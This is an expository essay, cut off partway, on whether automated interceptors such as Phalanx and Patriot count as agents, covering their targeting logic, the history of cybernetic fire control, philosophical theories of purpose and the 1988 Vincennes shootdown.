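# Whether automated interceptors such as Phalanx and Patriot count as agents

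## How Phalanx and Patriot find, choose and destroy a target

Phalanx is a radar-directed gun that defends a warship against missiles in the last seconds before they hit. Patriot is a ground-based missile battery that defends airfields, bases and troops against aircraft and ballistic missiles. The United States has had both in service since the 1980s. Either can detect, select and fire on an incoming threat without an order from a person at that moment.

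It is easy to argue either side of whether such a machine is an agent. In ordinary speech, an agent has a goal of its own and chooses its actions for their effect on that goal, as a guard dog does when it runs at a burglar. A tool serves the goal of the person using it. A Phalanx in automatic mode looks like an agent because it shoots down missiles with nobody at the trigger, but it also looks like a tool, an elaborate tripwire, because it can only shoot at things that come at the ship. The answer depends largely on how many of the choices in an engagement (the decision to fire at a particular target, and the firing that follows) the machine works out on the spot, and how many were made by people hours or years earlier. Strictly, an "interceptor" is only the gun round or missile that destroys the threat, while "automated interceptor" means the whole system that aims and fires it.

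### Phalanx

In October 1967 missiles from Egyptian patrol boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat*. Navies had built their air defenses against manned aircraft and had little that could stop a small, fast, low-flying missile. NavWeaps, an online reference on naval weapons, traces Phalanx to the alarm that followed. General Dynamics, the original manufacturer, took an Army anti-aircraft gun and automated it. The mount needs little from the ship besides clear deck, electricity, cooling water and a signal giving the ship's heading.

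The Phalanx mount carries two radars. The upper one, the search radar, turns 90 times a minute and picks up an approaching object at about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km). The computer then starts a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and heading. It rules out the object unless it is closing on the ship, has a heading and speed that would let it maneuver into the ship, and is moving at a speed between a set minimum and maximum.

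Engineers wrote these tests into the software before any engagement, though the crew can adjust the speed limits by hand. None of them checks whose aircraft it is. Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio query, a method called identification friend or foe (IFF), but Phalanx does not read the answer, so a friendly jet that flew at the ship fast enough would pass all three tests.

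The computer assigns a priority to each object that passes and can process up to six at a time. The lower radar, which aims the gun, locks onto the target at about 5 miles. The gun opens fire at about 2 miles, or at another range that the software computes as best. According to the U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), the gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft. At that rate, a full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts about 20 seconds. The rounds are unguided metal darts with no explosive.

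Phalanx corrects its aim as it fires, a method engineers call closed-loop spotting. Its radar tracks both the missile and the outgoing stream of rounds. The computer measures the gap between the two and turns the gun to shrink it, repeating the correction for as long as the gun fires. This is feedback in the strict sense, because the measured result of one action corrects the next. A gun without it fires at the target's predicted position and gets no information from a miss. NavWeaps reports that the third round is usually on target, but the correction can hardly be the reason, since at 75 rounds a second the third round leaves when the first has flown only about 30 meters. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) notes that the gun also scatters its shells on purpose to make up for pointing errors.

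The computer counts the target as destroyed when it vanishes from the radar or when its speed and direction change abruptly as the airframe breaks up. The gun then turns to the next threat or stops, and the search goes on.

The crew first has to load the gun, switch it on and put it in automatic mode. In manual mode the computer does the same work up to the last step, then shows a recommendation to fire, and an operator pulls the trigger. Even automatic mode has a manual override, according to the Federation of American Scientists' reference page *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*.

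People decide in advance what counts as a threat, what counts as a kill, and where the gun may not shoot. Software limits and mechanical stops keep it from firing into the ship's own structure. The computer calculates each target's track, the order in which to engage targets, when to open fire and where to aim. Its action space, the set of things it can do, consists only of pointing the gun and firing or holding fire.

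### Patriot

Patriot covers far more sky than Phalanx, often with friendly aircraft in it, so its computer has more to assess before a launch. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual for crews of the early version, describes an engagement in nine steps and omits only the secret numbers. The Army has upgraded the system several times since, so the manual's figures describe the Patriot of the 1980s.

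Patriot's basic unit is the fire unit, which consists of a radar, a control van containing the computer, a power plant, and up to eight launchers. The radar's flat face stays still while electronics steer the beam. Only the van has people in it during a fight. Two operators sit at consoles, and a third person runs the radios.

Search and tracking are the first two steps and run much as they do in Phalanx. The third, identification, is where the two systems differ most. Every few seconds the computer scores each track. Behavior that fits a friendly criterion, such as a valid IFF reply, adds points. Behavior that fits a hostile one, such as entering a prohibited zone or jamming the radar, subtracts them. If *w*ᵢ is the weight of criterion *i*, and *x*ᵢ is 1 when the track meets that criterion and 0 when it does not, the score is

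*S* = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

and the computer labels the track hostile, unknown, assumed friend or friend according to where *S* falls among fixed thresholds. The operators cannot change a weight. They can pick one of three complete sets of weights, for peacetime, for heightened alert and for war, so the same aircraft on the same flight path could count as unknown on Monday and hostile on Tuesday. They can also overrule a label by hand. A valid reply in the encrypted IFF mode beats both the score and the operator's label, and makes the track a "true friend" at once.

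In the fourth step, the computer checks whether the rules allow a shot. Commanders place each zone of sky under one of three statuses. Under "weapons free", the computer may automatically engage hostile and unknown tracks. Under "weapons tight", it may engage only hostile ones. Under "weapons hold", it may engage none, although an operator can still fire by hand at a hostile track. A track with any kind of friendly label never qualifies.

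Then comes the question of what the target threatens. The crew has entered a list of places to defend, each with a priority from 1 to 8, and a target takes the priority of the most important place it endangers. The computer also works out how long the shot can wait:

time to last launch = time for the target to reach the place − time for the missile to get there

If a bomber is 60 seconds from an airfield and a Patriot missile needs 25 seconds to reach the airfield's edge, the crew has 35 seconds to spare. If the difference is negative, the bomber could get through before any missile arrived. According to the manual, the fire unit defends its own radar and launchers only if the crew has put them on the list of assets to defend, with a priority number. This bears on agency because it means the designers gave the machine no standing goal of survival.

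Targets that pass enter a queue, which the computer re-evaluates once a second. It ranks them first by the priority of the place they threaten, so a bomber heading for a priority-1 airfield outranks one about to reach a priority-3 depot. Among targets with the same priority, those with less than ten seconds left before the last possible launch come first, followed by those that a missile can reach soonest. For each target, the computer keeps predicting where a missile launched now would intercept it, and waits until that point lies where a kill is likely.

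In automatic mode, the operators or the battalion staff set a further delay, the override time, of between 0 and 30 seconds. A target must stay in view in the queue for at least that long before the system fires, so a setting of zero does not guarantee any pause.

The eighth step picks a launcher, reserves radar time for guiding the missile and sends a last IFF query. A valid encrypted reply cancels the shot. If the IFF equipment is out of order, the system skips the query and continues. After launch, the computer checks whether contact with the missile ends when expected. If it does, the computer records a probable kill. If no confirmation follows within a set period, it records a miss and returns the target for evaluation.

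People supplied every value in this chain, from the point weights to the list of airfields. The computer uses those values and the current situation to calculate, for example, that a missile from launcher five should intercept the third of nine aircraft at a given second. Nobody worked out that result beforehand, and it may change a second later.

Patriot's two modes differ only in the operator's role in firing. In semi-automatic mode the system proposes targets in order, and an operator must command each engagement. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on the system in the late 1970s, complains that automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence the firing logic while it runs. The 1987 manual describes many switches,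 zones and settings, but crews set most of them before the fight. Once a launch is seconds away, operators can do little except stop it.

The two accounts also differ on which mode the Army wanted. Hawley recalls that when Patriot first entered service, the guidance to crews was to stay out of automatic mode because the software handled ambiguous situations badly. The manual, from three years later, calls automatic the preferred mode "because of the anticipated intensity of future conflicts". Both may be right for their time. Either way, commanders chose how much to delegate by choosing the mode, and the same hardware supported both modes.

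After launch, the older Patriot missiles depend heavily on equipment on the ground. The radar tracks the missile, and the computer in the van sends it steering commands until it is close to the target. A method called track-via-missile then takes over. The radar lights up the target, and the missile picks up the reflection and radios its measurements to the ground. These are better than the radar's own measurements because the missile is nearer to the target. The computer in the van uses them to calculate a correction, which the radar sends to the missile. This process repeats until the intercept.

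The newer PAC-3 missile carries its own precise seeker and strikes the target directly, while older types burst beside it, according to a later U.S. Army manual chapter, *Patriot Air Defense System*. The crew can still intervene after launching either type. Hawley writes that the operator can abort a missile in flight, and according to the 1987 manual, switching off the radar is enough to destroy any missile in flight.

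### Why nobody waits for an order

Suppose that a ship's radar first detects an anti-ship missile 5 km away, and that the missile flies at 300 m/s, a little under the speed of sound. It would reach the ship in about 17 seconds. NavWeaps gives the Phalanx gun's effective range as 1,490 meters, so the missile would be within that range for only about the last 5 seconds. The table shows this case alongside the distances at which, according to NavWeaps, Phalanx searches, locks on and fires, assuming all its miles are nautical. It also includes a missile flying at twice the speed of sound.

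| Point in the engagement | Distance | Seconds left at 300 m/s | Seconds left at 680 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search radar picks up the missile | 18.5 km | 62 | 27 |
| Tracking radar locks on | 9.3 km | 31 | 14 |
| Late first sighting | 5 km | 17 | 7 |
| Gun opens fire | 3.7 km | 12 | 5 |
| Missile enters effective range | 1.5 km | 5 | 2 |
| Gun loses most of its effect | 0.5 km | 1.7 | 0.7 |

The last row comes from the National Academies, which rate the gun's effectiveness as low inside half a kilometer. If a missile breaks up that close, its wreckage keeps flying toward the ship, so the gun helps only if it sets off the warhead. The slower missile therefore spends about 3.3 seconds in the zone where the gun is useful, and the gun can fire about 250 rounds in that time.

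A sailor can press a button within seventeen seconds, but not if they must first notice a new mark on a screen, work out what it is, report it and get permission to fire. A second missile a few seconds behind the first leaves even less time. If a crew needed an order for each shot, the order would often come after the missile had hit. Kunstmann (2025) writes in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, a Navy article, that such guns exist for responses that "exceed human reaction times".

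The time a Patriot operator has depends on the target. An aircraft 45 km away flying at 250 m/s takes three minutes to arrive, which is long enough for an operator to act. Hawley, who criticizes the use of automatic mode against aircraft, accepts that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for a person to take part directly. The case for taking people out of the firing decision therefore applies only to particular threats. It also covers only the last step, since people have hours before even the fastest engagement to choose the mode, the zones and the priorities.

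### In service in 2026

Both systems remain in front-line use. The U.S. Navy first installed the current Phalanx, Block 1B, in 1999. This version added an infrared sensor and the ability to fire on small boats, helicopters and drones. According to *Last line of defense*, by the manufacturer RTX, it also gave operators control stations where they can see and identify a target before the gun engages it. Kunstmann lists a land-based version that defends against rockets and mortar shells, a ship-based missile launcher (SeaRAM) that uses the Phalanx sensors, and the use of the Phalanx mount as a platform for lasers. The U.S. Army and many allies use Patriot, and its crews have fought in Ukraine and in the 2026 war with Iran. Patriot fire units now mix missile types. *Patriot Advanced Capability (PAC)-3*, by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), reports a 2018 test in which one engagement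 paired two kinds of PAC-3 and another paired a PAC-3 with an upgraded older missile.

Phalanx has also lost some of its independence. The National Academies describe the original system as "completely autonomous" and later ones as tied into their ships' combat systems. FAS explains that on those ships, the central command system can control the gun's sensors, modes and firing rules.

### Three places to draw the line

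All this makes it hard to say which object the question about agency concerns. There are three candidates.

The smallest system that might count as an agent is the missile in flight. A PAC-3 near its target senses where the target is, corrects its course and collides with it, which at least resembles the pursuit of a goal. A Phalanx round, by contrast, goes where the barrel pointed. An older Patriot missile is steered by a computer in a van many kilometers away, so the missile alone contains only part of the feedback loop.

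The possible agent could also be the whole fire unit, meaning the radar, the computer and the launcher or gun together. Phalanx in automatic mode is the clearest example. A single mount on the deck does everything from first detection to cease-fire, including selecting the target, which no missile in flight does for itself. Of the machines discussed here, it is the best candidate for an agent in the plain sense.

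The widest definition of the system includes the crew. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies and ranks targets and recommends which to engage, an operator orders the shot, and the computer picks the launcher and guides the missile. Neither the computer nor the operator carries out the engagement alone. The fire unit and its crew together certainly pursue a goal, but the crew members are agents even without the weapon, so this doesn't show that the machine is one.

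Even the widest of these boundaries can leave out part of the engagement. DOT&E reported a later test in which THAAD, a different missile-defense system, detected and tracked a short-range ballistic missile and passed the tracking data to Patriot. Patriot launched two interceptors and hit the target at a longer range than usual, with the help of a radar that belonged to neither the fire unit nor its crew.

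## Anti-aircraft fire control and the idea of a purposeful machine, 1940–1999

Philosophers and engineers have argued since the 1940s about whether a machine that chases a target has a purpose of its own. The argument grew out of an attempt to shoot down bombers. In September 1940, during German air raids on Britain, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, and offered to help (Najafi and Galison 2003, *The Ontology of the Enemy*). By December he had a government contract to study prediction, and he then hired the electrical engineer Julian Bigelow.

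### A machine to predict a pilot

A heavy anti-aircraft shell needed 20 seconds or more to reach a high bomber, so gunners had to aim where the bomber would be by then. A computing device called the predictor calculated this position. The simplest method multiplied the plane's velocity by the shell's flight time and added the result to the plane's present position. Wiener (1942) explained why this often failed in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, his final report on the project. No pilot flies perfectly straight, tracking instruments add errors, and any error in the measured speed causes a larger miss the longer the shell is in the air. An error of 5 yards a second becomes a miss of 100 yards after 20 seconds.

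Wiener and Bigelow's first design, an electrical circuit, predicted well when the plane flew straight but swung wildly whenever it turned. Tuning could not fix this, because a circuit sensitive enough to follow the plane closely also overreacted to sudden changes, and a less sensitive one predicted badly.

They turned to statistics. Wiener took the recorded position of a real aircraft once a second and calculated autocorrelations from it. An autocorrelation is the average product of one value in a series and the value a set number of steps later, and it measures how strongly the past of the series constrains its future. From these averages he derived eleven weights. The predicted position 20 seconds ahead was a weighted sum of the eleven latest readings:

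*X*′(*n* + 20) = *Y*₀*X*(*n*) + *Y*₁*X*(*n* − 1) + … + *Y*₁₀*X*(*n* − 10)

Here *X*(*n*) is the position at second *n*, and the *Y*s are the weights. Wiener chose the weights that minimized the average squared distance between predicted and actual positions.

The Army wanted hits, but the number of hits is hard to handle mathematically, and Wiener admitted that squared error was a flawed substitute. A burst 100 yards from a bomber is about as useless as one a mile away, yet the squared error of the mile miss is some 300 times larger. Even for this early machine, the designers chose a goal that was convenient but differed from what its users wanted.

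To test the circuit, Bigelow built an apparatus in which a person used a deliberately awkward control to chase a moving spot of light along a wall with a second spot. The circuit predicted the person's movements. George Stibitz of Bell Labs, who supervised the project, tried it and remembered "the feeling of having my mind read". Warren Weaver, the mathematician who ran the government's fire-control committee, wondered whether the device was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle". *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (Mindell 1996), a history of control engineering, quotes both men.

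Its main rival, the simple memory-point method, drew a straight line from the plane's position ten seconds ago to its position now and extended the line by 20 seconds. If *X*(*n*) is the position at second *n*, the predicted position is 3*X*(*n*) − 2*X*(*n* − 10). For a plane that was at 1,000 yards ten seconds ago and is at 2,000 now, the predicted position when the shell arrives is 4,000 yards.

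Wiener compared the methods on two flights that the Army had recorded in North Carolina, courses 303 and 304. He counted a hit whenever the prediction fell within 40 yards of the plane. On course 303, from which he had taken his weights, his predictions were the closer ones 90 times out of 134, but they scored only 43 hits to the simple method's 41. On course 304, with the same weights, he lost by 48 to 53. In January 1943 he reported a further comparison, in which he dropped the ten-second limit on how much of the past his method could use:

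| Method | Hits, course 303 | Hits, course 304 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from a fixed starting point | 6 | 35 | 41 |
| Straight line from the position 10 seconds back | 22 | 55 | 77 |
| Straight line with Wiener's statistical correction | 23 | 49 | 72 |

Over the two flights together, Wiener's method scored fewer hits than the ten-second line, although Mindell writes that it was marginally more effective than the simple method. Wiener advised against building new apparatus. He thought the main problem was that a pilot has a good chance of changing course during the shell's 20 seconds in the air, which no analysis of the plane's past path can predict. He also said that two flights were too few to design from, and that a proper study would need dozens and probably hundreds. The committee ended the contract that month, after spending a little over $30,000 on Wiener's work.

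The Army's automated guns went into action without Wiener's predictor. They combined the SCR-584 radar, Bell Labs' M-9 electrical predictor, and motors that turned the gun. The M-9 still assumed that a target held a constant altitude, and bomber pilots soon learned to vary theirs. In June 1944 Germany began launching pilotless V-1 flying bombs at London, which an automatic control system flew straight and level. By Mindell's figures, the guns shot down 343 of them in the first month and 1,286 in the next six weeks, after commanders had moved the guns to the coast, where they could fire without restriction. Many of the shells carried a proximity fuze, a tiny radar that set off the explosive near the target. Mindell likens each such shell to a one-dimensional guided missile, because it could react to the target by bursting but could not steer.

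Galison, a historian of science, stresses that the success of Wiener's project depended partly on how he imagined the enemy pilot. Wiener had to treat the pilot as a mechanism with regular habits. Once a person is treated this way, it is easy to think of a mechanism as having a purpose.

### Behavior, Purpose and Teleology

Wiener and Bigelow took that step with Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist at Harvard Medical School, in a seven-page paper published the month the contract ended. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the paper directly to the predictor. According to Gaian Systems' *Organism and Artifact*, the anthropologist Margaret Mead later called it "the first great paper on cybernetics", the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

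Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, study an object only from outside. They compare what goes in with what comes out and ignore what the object consists of. Behavior, for them, is any change in an object with respect to its surroundings, and they divide it step by step:

- Behavior is active when the object supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone is passive, because the thrower supplied the energy.
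- Active behavior is purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event.
- Purposeful behavior has feedback when signals from the goal correct it on the way. A snake striking at a frog has none, because the strike is over before its nerves could report an error.
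- Behavior with feedback is predictive when the object heads for the place where the goal is going to be. An amoeba merely follows a source, while a cat runs ahead of the mouse.

Predictions also differ in order, which is the number of paths that must be predicted. A cat chasing a mouse predicts only the mouse's path, but a person throwing a stone at a moving target must predict the paths of both the target and the stone.

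Scientists distrusted the word "teleology", the explanation of things by their ends, because it seemed to make a future event the cause of a present one. Rosenblueth and colleagues kept the word but restricted it to behavior under feedback. This removed the difficulty, because an object under feedback responds to the present gap between its state and the goal.

In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow argued that not every machine has a purpose. A clock runs in an orderly way but toward no final condition. A gun can serve a person's purpose, but someone could also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how the gun itself works. Their example of a machine that is purposeful in itself is a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism.

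The fault that had spoiled the first predictor provided the link with physiology. When feedback is poorly damped, a machine following a light overshoots, corrects too hard and swings wider and wider until it misses. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull, make similar swings when they lift a glass of water to their mouths, and they spill the water. Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback.

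### Phalanx and Patriot in the 1943 scheme

Applied to modern interceptors, the scheme gives different answers for different parts of the same weapon:

| Object | Active | Purposeful | Feedback | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx round in flight | No | No | No | No |
| Phalanx mount, firing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, second order |
| Older Patriot missile with its ground radar and computer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
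| PAC-3 missile near its target | Yes | Yes | Yes, from its own seeker | Yes |

The Phalanx gun alone is like the gun in the 1943 paper, which has no goal of its own. The mount as a whole is closer to the paper's torpedo, because closed-loop spotting measures how far the rounds miss and uses that to correct the aim. A 1940s battery firing shells without proximity fuzes resembled the paper's snake, since nothing could correct a shell after it left the barrel.

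The scheme readily counts interceptors as purposeful, but it has no division for choosing among goals, which is the feature that seems most like a decision. A Phalanx that ranks six incoming missiles, a torpedo that follows the only ship in range, and a Patriot fire unit that holds fire because a track is labeled friendly all fall into the same class. Because the scheme identifies only pursuit, anyone who thinks agency lies in selecting the target needs a further test.

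### How a homing missile steers

The 1943 paper did not specify how a machine should steer at a moving target. Most homing missiles use some form of proportional navigation, a rule that engineers worked out in the 1940s. It rests on a principle sailors know, that if another ship stays on the same compass bearing while getting closer, the two ships will collide.

For a missile, the line of sight is the imaginary line from the missile to its target. If that line keeps a constant direction while the gap closes, the missile will hit. If the line rotates, the missile has to turn in the same direction, and harder the faster the line rotates:

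*a* = *N* × *V* × *ω*

Here *a* is the missile's sideways acceleration, *V* is the speed at which the gap closes, *ω* is the line's rate of turn in radians per second, and *N* is a constant that designers usually set between 3 and 5. With *N* = 4, a closing speed of 1,500 m/s and a line turning at 0.01 radians per second, the commanded acceleration is 4 × 1,500 × 0.01 = 60 m/s², or about 6 g.

Nothing in the formula refers to a collision, or to the future at all. It can look like a mere reflex. But engineers can write the same command another way. Suppose the missile is 4,500 meters from the target, so that three seconds remain. A line of sight turning at 0.01 radians per second means that the target is drifting sideways, relative to the missile, at 4,500 × 0.01 = 45 m/s. If nobody steered, the missile would miss by 3 × 45 = 135 meters. For a target flying straight, and for small angles,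 proportional navigation is equivalent to

*a* = *N* × predicted miss ÷ (time left)²

which gives 4 × 135 ÷ 9 = 60 m/s², the same command as before. This version reads like foresight, because it forecasts a failure and acts to prevent it. Two missiles, one with each formula in its computer, would fly the same path.

So whether a missile "seeks" its target cannot depend on whether its equation mentions the future. The simplicity of the rule doesn't settle the question either. Brighton, Thomas and Taylor (2017) fitted GPS trackers to peregrine falcons and found that proportional navigation describes their attacks well, with a lower constant than missiles use, yet falcons clearly seek their prey. A falcon also gets hungry, chooses when to hunt and gives up hopeless chases, and the formula includes none of this. If a missile lacks something that a falcon has, the difference probably lies there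 and not in the steering.

Rosenblueth and colleagues considered a missile's steering enough to make it purposeful. The missile heads for where its target will be, as a cat does when chasing a mouse, and their method rules out looking inside it for anything resembling foresight.

### Taylor's attack and the reply

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, thought the 1943 paper's definitions were so broad that they covered almost everything. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that if behavior is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, then a still object behaves whenever other things move around it. He also criticized the word "correlation", which the 1943 paper uses for the relation between an object and its goal without defining it. In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation.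 By that definition, if a missile runs out of fuel and falls in a field, the nearest barn could have been its goal, because the missile comes to rest in a definite relation to it.

In 1950, *Philosophy of Science* printed Taylor's attack, an answer by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Taylor's rejoinder. In the answer, *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that there was "little, if anything" in their earlier paper to which Taylor did not object. They maintained their main claim that observers should judge purpose by the same visible signs in machines as in living things. Their example, which Gary Cziko later quoted in *The Things We Do*, is a car chasing a man down a road to run him over. They asked what important difference it would make to an account of the car's behavior if mechanical sensors and controls steered it instead of a driver.

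The car with mechanical controls behaves like a homing missile. If the man jumps aside, it swerves after him just as the driver's car would, and on that evidence the two cars do seem alike. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied less convincingly to Taylor's complaint that the definition was too wide, because they widened it to include even passive things, such as a compass needle swinging to the north. If a compass needle has a purpose, we learn little from calling an interceptor purposeful.

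In his rejoinder, Taylor argued that purposeful behavior comes from a desire for some future state and a belief, perhaps unconscious, that the behavior will bring it about. The driver wants the man dead and thinks that steering left will kill him. On this test, the only purposes in a Patriot battery are those of its operators and of the commanders who wrote the list of places to defend. The test will seem right to anyone who thinks purpose is an inner state that explains behavior. Wiener thought it excluded machines by definition, when their observable behavior gave no reason to exclude them.

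### The missing target

In *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959), the Harvard philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a problem that sharper definitions could not fix. He considered a cat crouching at an empty mousehole, plainly waiting for a mouse. Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined a goal as a relation to another object, and feedback as signals from that object. With no mouse, there is no object for the cat to relate to or receive signals from, so by their definition the cat has no such goal.

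Interceptors often face this problem. A missile may chase a decoy, a false track produced by radar clutter, or a target that another missile destroyed a second earlier. If two identical missiles leave neighboring launchers, one toward a real aircraft and the other toward a false track, the 1943 definition oddly gives only the first a purpose, even though both work in the same way.

One possible answer is that the second missile is pursuing whatever its computer's record describes. The tracks in a Phalanx or Patriot computer are such records, and a record can describe something that does not exist. So can a person's beliefs, which is why Taylor's account can handle the empty mousehole. But this answer requires examining what is stored inside the machine, which the 1943 method deliberately left out. This answer also raises the question of what makes the stored numbers a description of an aircraft,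 rather than numbers that engineers interpret that way.

Scheffler raised the related difficulty of too many goals. A missile that strikes an aircraft also reaches a certain patch of sky and the source of a radar reflection. Feedback rules out the patch of sky as the goal, since the missile abandons it when the aircraft turns. It does not distinguish the aircraft from the reflection, because the two travel together until the aircraft releases a decoy. A missile that then follows the stronger reflection was arguably pursuing reflections all along.

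### Persistence under disturbance

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science at Columbia, described goal-directedness in a way that requires neither a target nor a mind. On his account, a system that is in a certain state, or moving toward it, is goal-directed toward that state if, when a change in one part would take the system off course, other parts would change to compensate. The human body keeps its blood at about 90 percent water in this way. If the level rises, the kidneys remove more water.

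Nagel required that the parts be independent of one another, which excludes cases like a marble in a bowl. The marble otherwise seems to pass as well, since it rolls back to the bottom after a push. But the force that returns it follows directly from how far it has moved, so there are not two separate things, one compensating for the other. Phalanx meets the requirement because its barrel can point anywhere, regardless of where the incoming missile is, and only the radar and computer make it follow the missile.

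The account also avoids the problem of the empty mousehole, because it concerns what a system would do. The missile flying at a false track would have turned if the track had turned.

Nagel's account also allows for degrees of goal-directedness, which a yes-or-no test would miss. A Phalanx mount corrects for vibration, drifting rounds and a swerving target, but it can do nothing about running out of ammunition. A Patriot fire unit can fire again after a miss, while a single missile cannot make a second attempt. By this measure the fire unit is more goal-directed than the missile, and the fire unit together with its crew, who can reload and change the settings, is more goal-directed still.

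The weakness of Nagel's standard for goal-directedness is that a very large class of things still meets it. One is the flush toilet, Cziko's first example of a feedback device in *The Things We Do*, which refills its tank to the same level however much water has left it. Few people would call a toilet an agent, so persistence may be necessary for agency, but it can hardly be sufficient.

### Dennett and the thermostat

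Daniel Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts, shifted the question to how we predict a thing's behavior. *The Intentional Stance* (1987) describes three ways to do this, which *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto et al., 2025) summarizes as part of a wider argument about agency. The physical stance uses the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that the thing works as designed. The intentional stance treats it as having beliefs and desires and predicts that it will act to satisfy those desires in light of those beliefs. For Dennett, a thing really has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behavior reliably and extensively. A thermostat barely qualifies, as something that "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "believes" that the room is too cold.

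The danger is that anyone can attribute a goal to anything. Abel and colleagues note that one could credit a rock with the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. Dennett replies to such cases that attributing a goal is justified only if it helps us predict something that would be harder to predict from the simpler stances, and the rock's "goal" does not help us predict anything new.

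Attributing desires to Phalanx does little to help us predict what it will do. If it wanted to protect the ship from enemies, we would expect it to spare a friendly jet, but it may not, because it does not read the jet's identification signal. We could say instead that it wants to stop anything that comes at the ship within a certain range of speeds. That predicts its behavior correctly, but only because the "desire" repeats the tests in the software, which we already knew from the design stance.

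Patriot does somewhat better. Someone who knows only that it "wants" to protect the most valuable places can guess that it will engage a bomber heading for the airfield before one heading for the depot, without knowing how the queue works. An attacking pilot would be wise to think of it this way, but an engineer with the manual gains much less from doing so. Whether a Patriot fire unit has goals therefore depends partly on who is predicting its behavior and what they know. Dennett accepted part of this but insisted that the patterns in behavior are real whether or not anyone notices them. Researchers have since turned his idea into a formal comparison between goal-based and mechanical descriptions of a system.

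### Whose goal is it?

Fred Dretske thought that predicting a machine's movements, however well, could not show that they were its own actions. In *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999) he began from the uncontroversial point that an agent's movements have causes inside it, which is also true of a thermostat's. A metal strip in the thermostat bends as the room cools, closing a switch that starts the furnace. The bend also carries the information that the room is cold. Dretske asked whether the strip starts the furnace *because* its bend carries that information.

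He answered that it does not, at least not in the way that matters. The bend would close the switch whatever it indicated, and what it indicates explains only why the engineer connected the strip to the furnace. When a person puts on a coat because she believes it is cold, by contrast, the content of her belief helps to explain her movement.

Plants don't qualify as agents for the same reason, except that natural selection, rather than an engineer, set up their responses. Dretske's example is the scarlet gilia, whose flowers turn from red to white in summer as the hummingbirds that pollinate it leave and the moths that prefer pale flowers remain. Something inside the plant triggers the change, but the plant did not learn that connection. A bird that falls ill after eating a poisonous butterfly does learn to avoid that wing pattern. The sight of the wings now controls its movements because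 of what they turned out to indicate to that bird. For Dretske, agency begins with this kind of learning.

On Dretske's view, the case against interceptors is clear. A high closing speed on the radar leads Phalanx to fire because programmers knew what a high closing speed usually means. The gun's response is like a blink, which protects the eye well but which nobody counts as something the person did. Dretske's argument does not exclude all machines, however. An interceptor that had learned from its own engagements which tracks to fire on might count as an agent, even if it behaved exactly like one that engineers had programmed by hand. Some will see this as a reason to reject his account, since no test of the two machines' present behavior could tell them apart. Dretske would reply that the question is why a machine does what it does, and that the answer depends partly on its history.

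Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, reach a similar verdict with a different test. They count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions affected the world differently. If someone rebuilt a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have made a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count. Phalanx would also fail to adapt if a technician crossed two wires so that a command to turn left swung the gun right. Each correction would push the aim further off, and the people who maintain the gun would find and fix the fault.

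Ernst von Glasersfeld, in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), likewise distinguished the instrumental purpose of missile-steering devices from other kinds of purpose. An instrument's goal guides it, but the reason it has that goal comes from the people who made and used it. This fits Phalanx and Patriot, whose goal shows in every steering correction, but which contain the reason for protecting a particular ship or airfield only as a setting that someone entered.

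Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, argues that a moving object's direction comes from outside it. *Teleology*, a Duke page on his research, compares a homing torpedo with a bacterium finding food and a cell migrating through an embryo. He thinks each finds its path and stays on it because something larger surrounds and steers it, such as the sound spreading from a ship or the chemicals spreading from the food. For an older Patriot missile in its last seconds, the surrounding thing is its own side's radar beam, reflected from the target.

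## What combat use showed about who decides, 1988–2026

After an air-defense accident, a board of inquiry has to work out, sometimes second by second, which choices the operators made and which the equipment made. A shot at the wrong target can come from a person's bad decision, a fixed rule that did not fit the situation, or a machine selecting a target that nobody had in mind. The last of these would be the best evidence of something like agency.

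### Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, which links a warship's radar, computers and missile launchers and protects a group of ships, while Phalanx protects only one.

Crew members told the captain that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending toward them. Navy investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty later compared the crew's reports with the data Aegis had recorded and found that the aircraft had climbed steadily and its transponder had sent a civilian code. The captain, relying on the crew's reports, authorized the two missiles that destroyed it.

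The ship and its crew carried out this engagement together, and the error was human. Aegis could fire without an order, but here it required one. Under stress, the operators misreported the correct information on their screens.

### The clock at Dhahran

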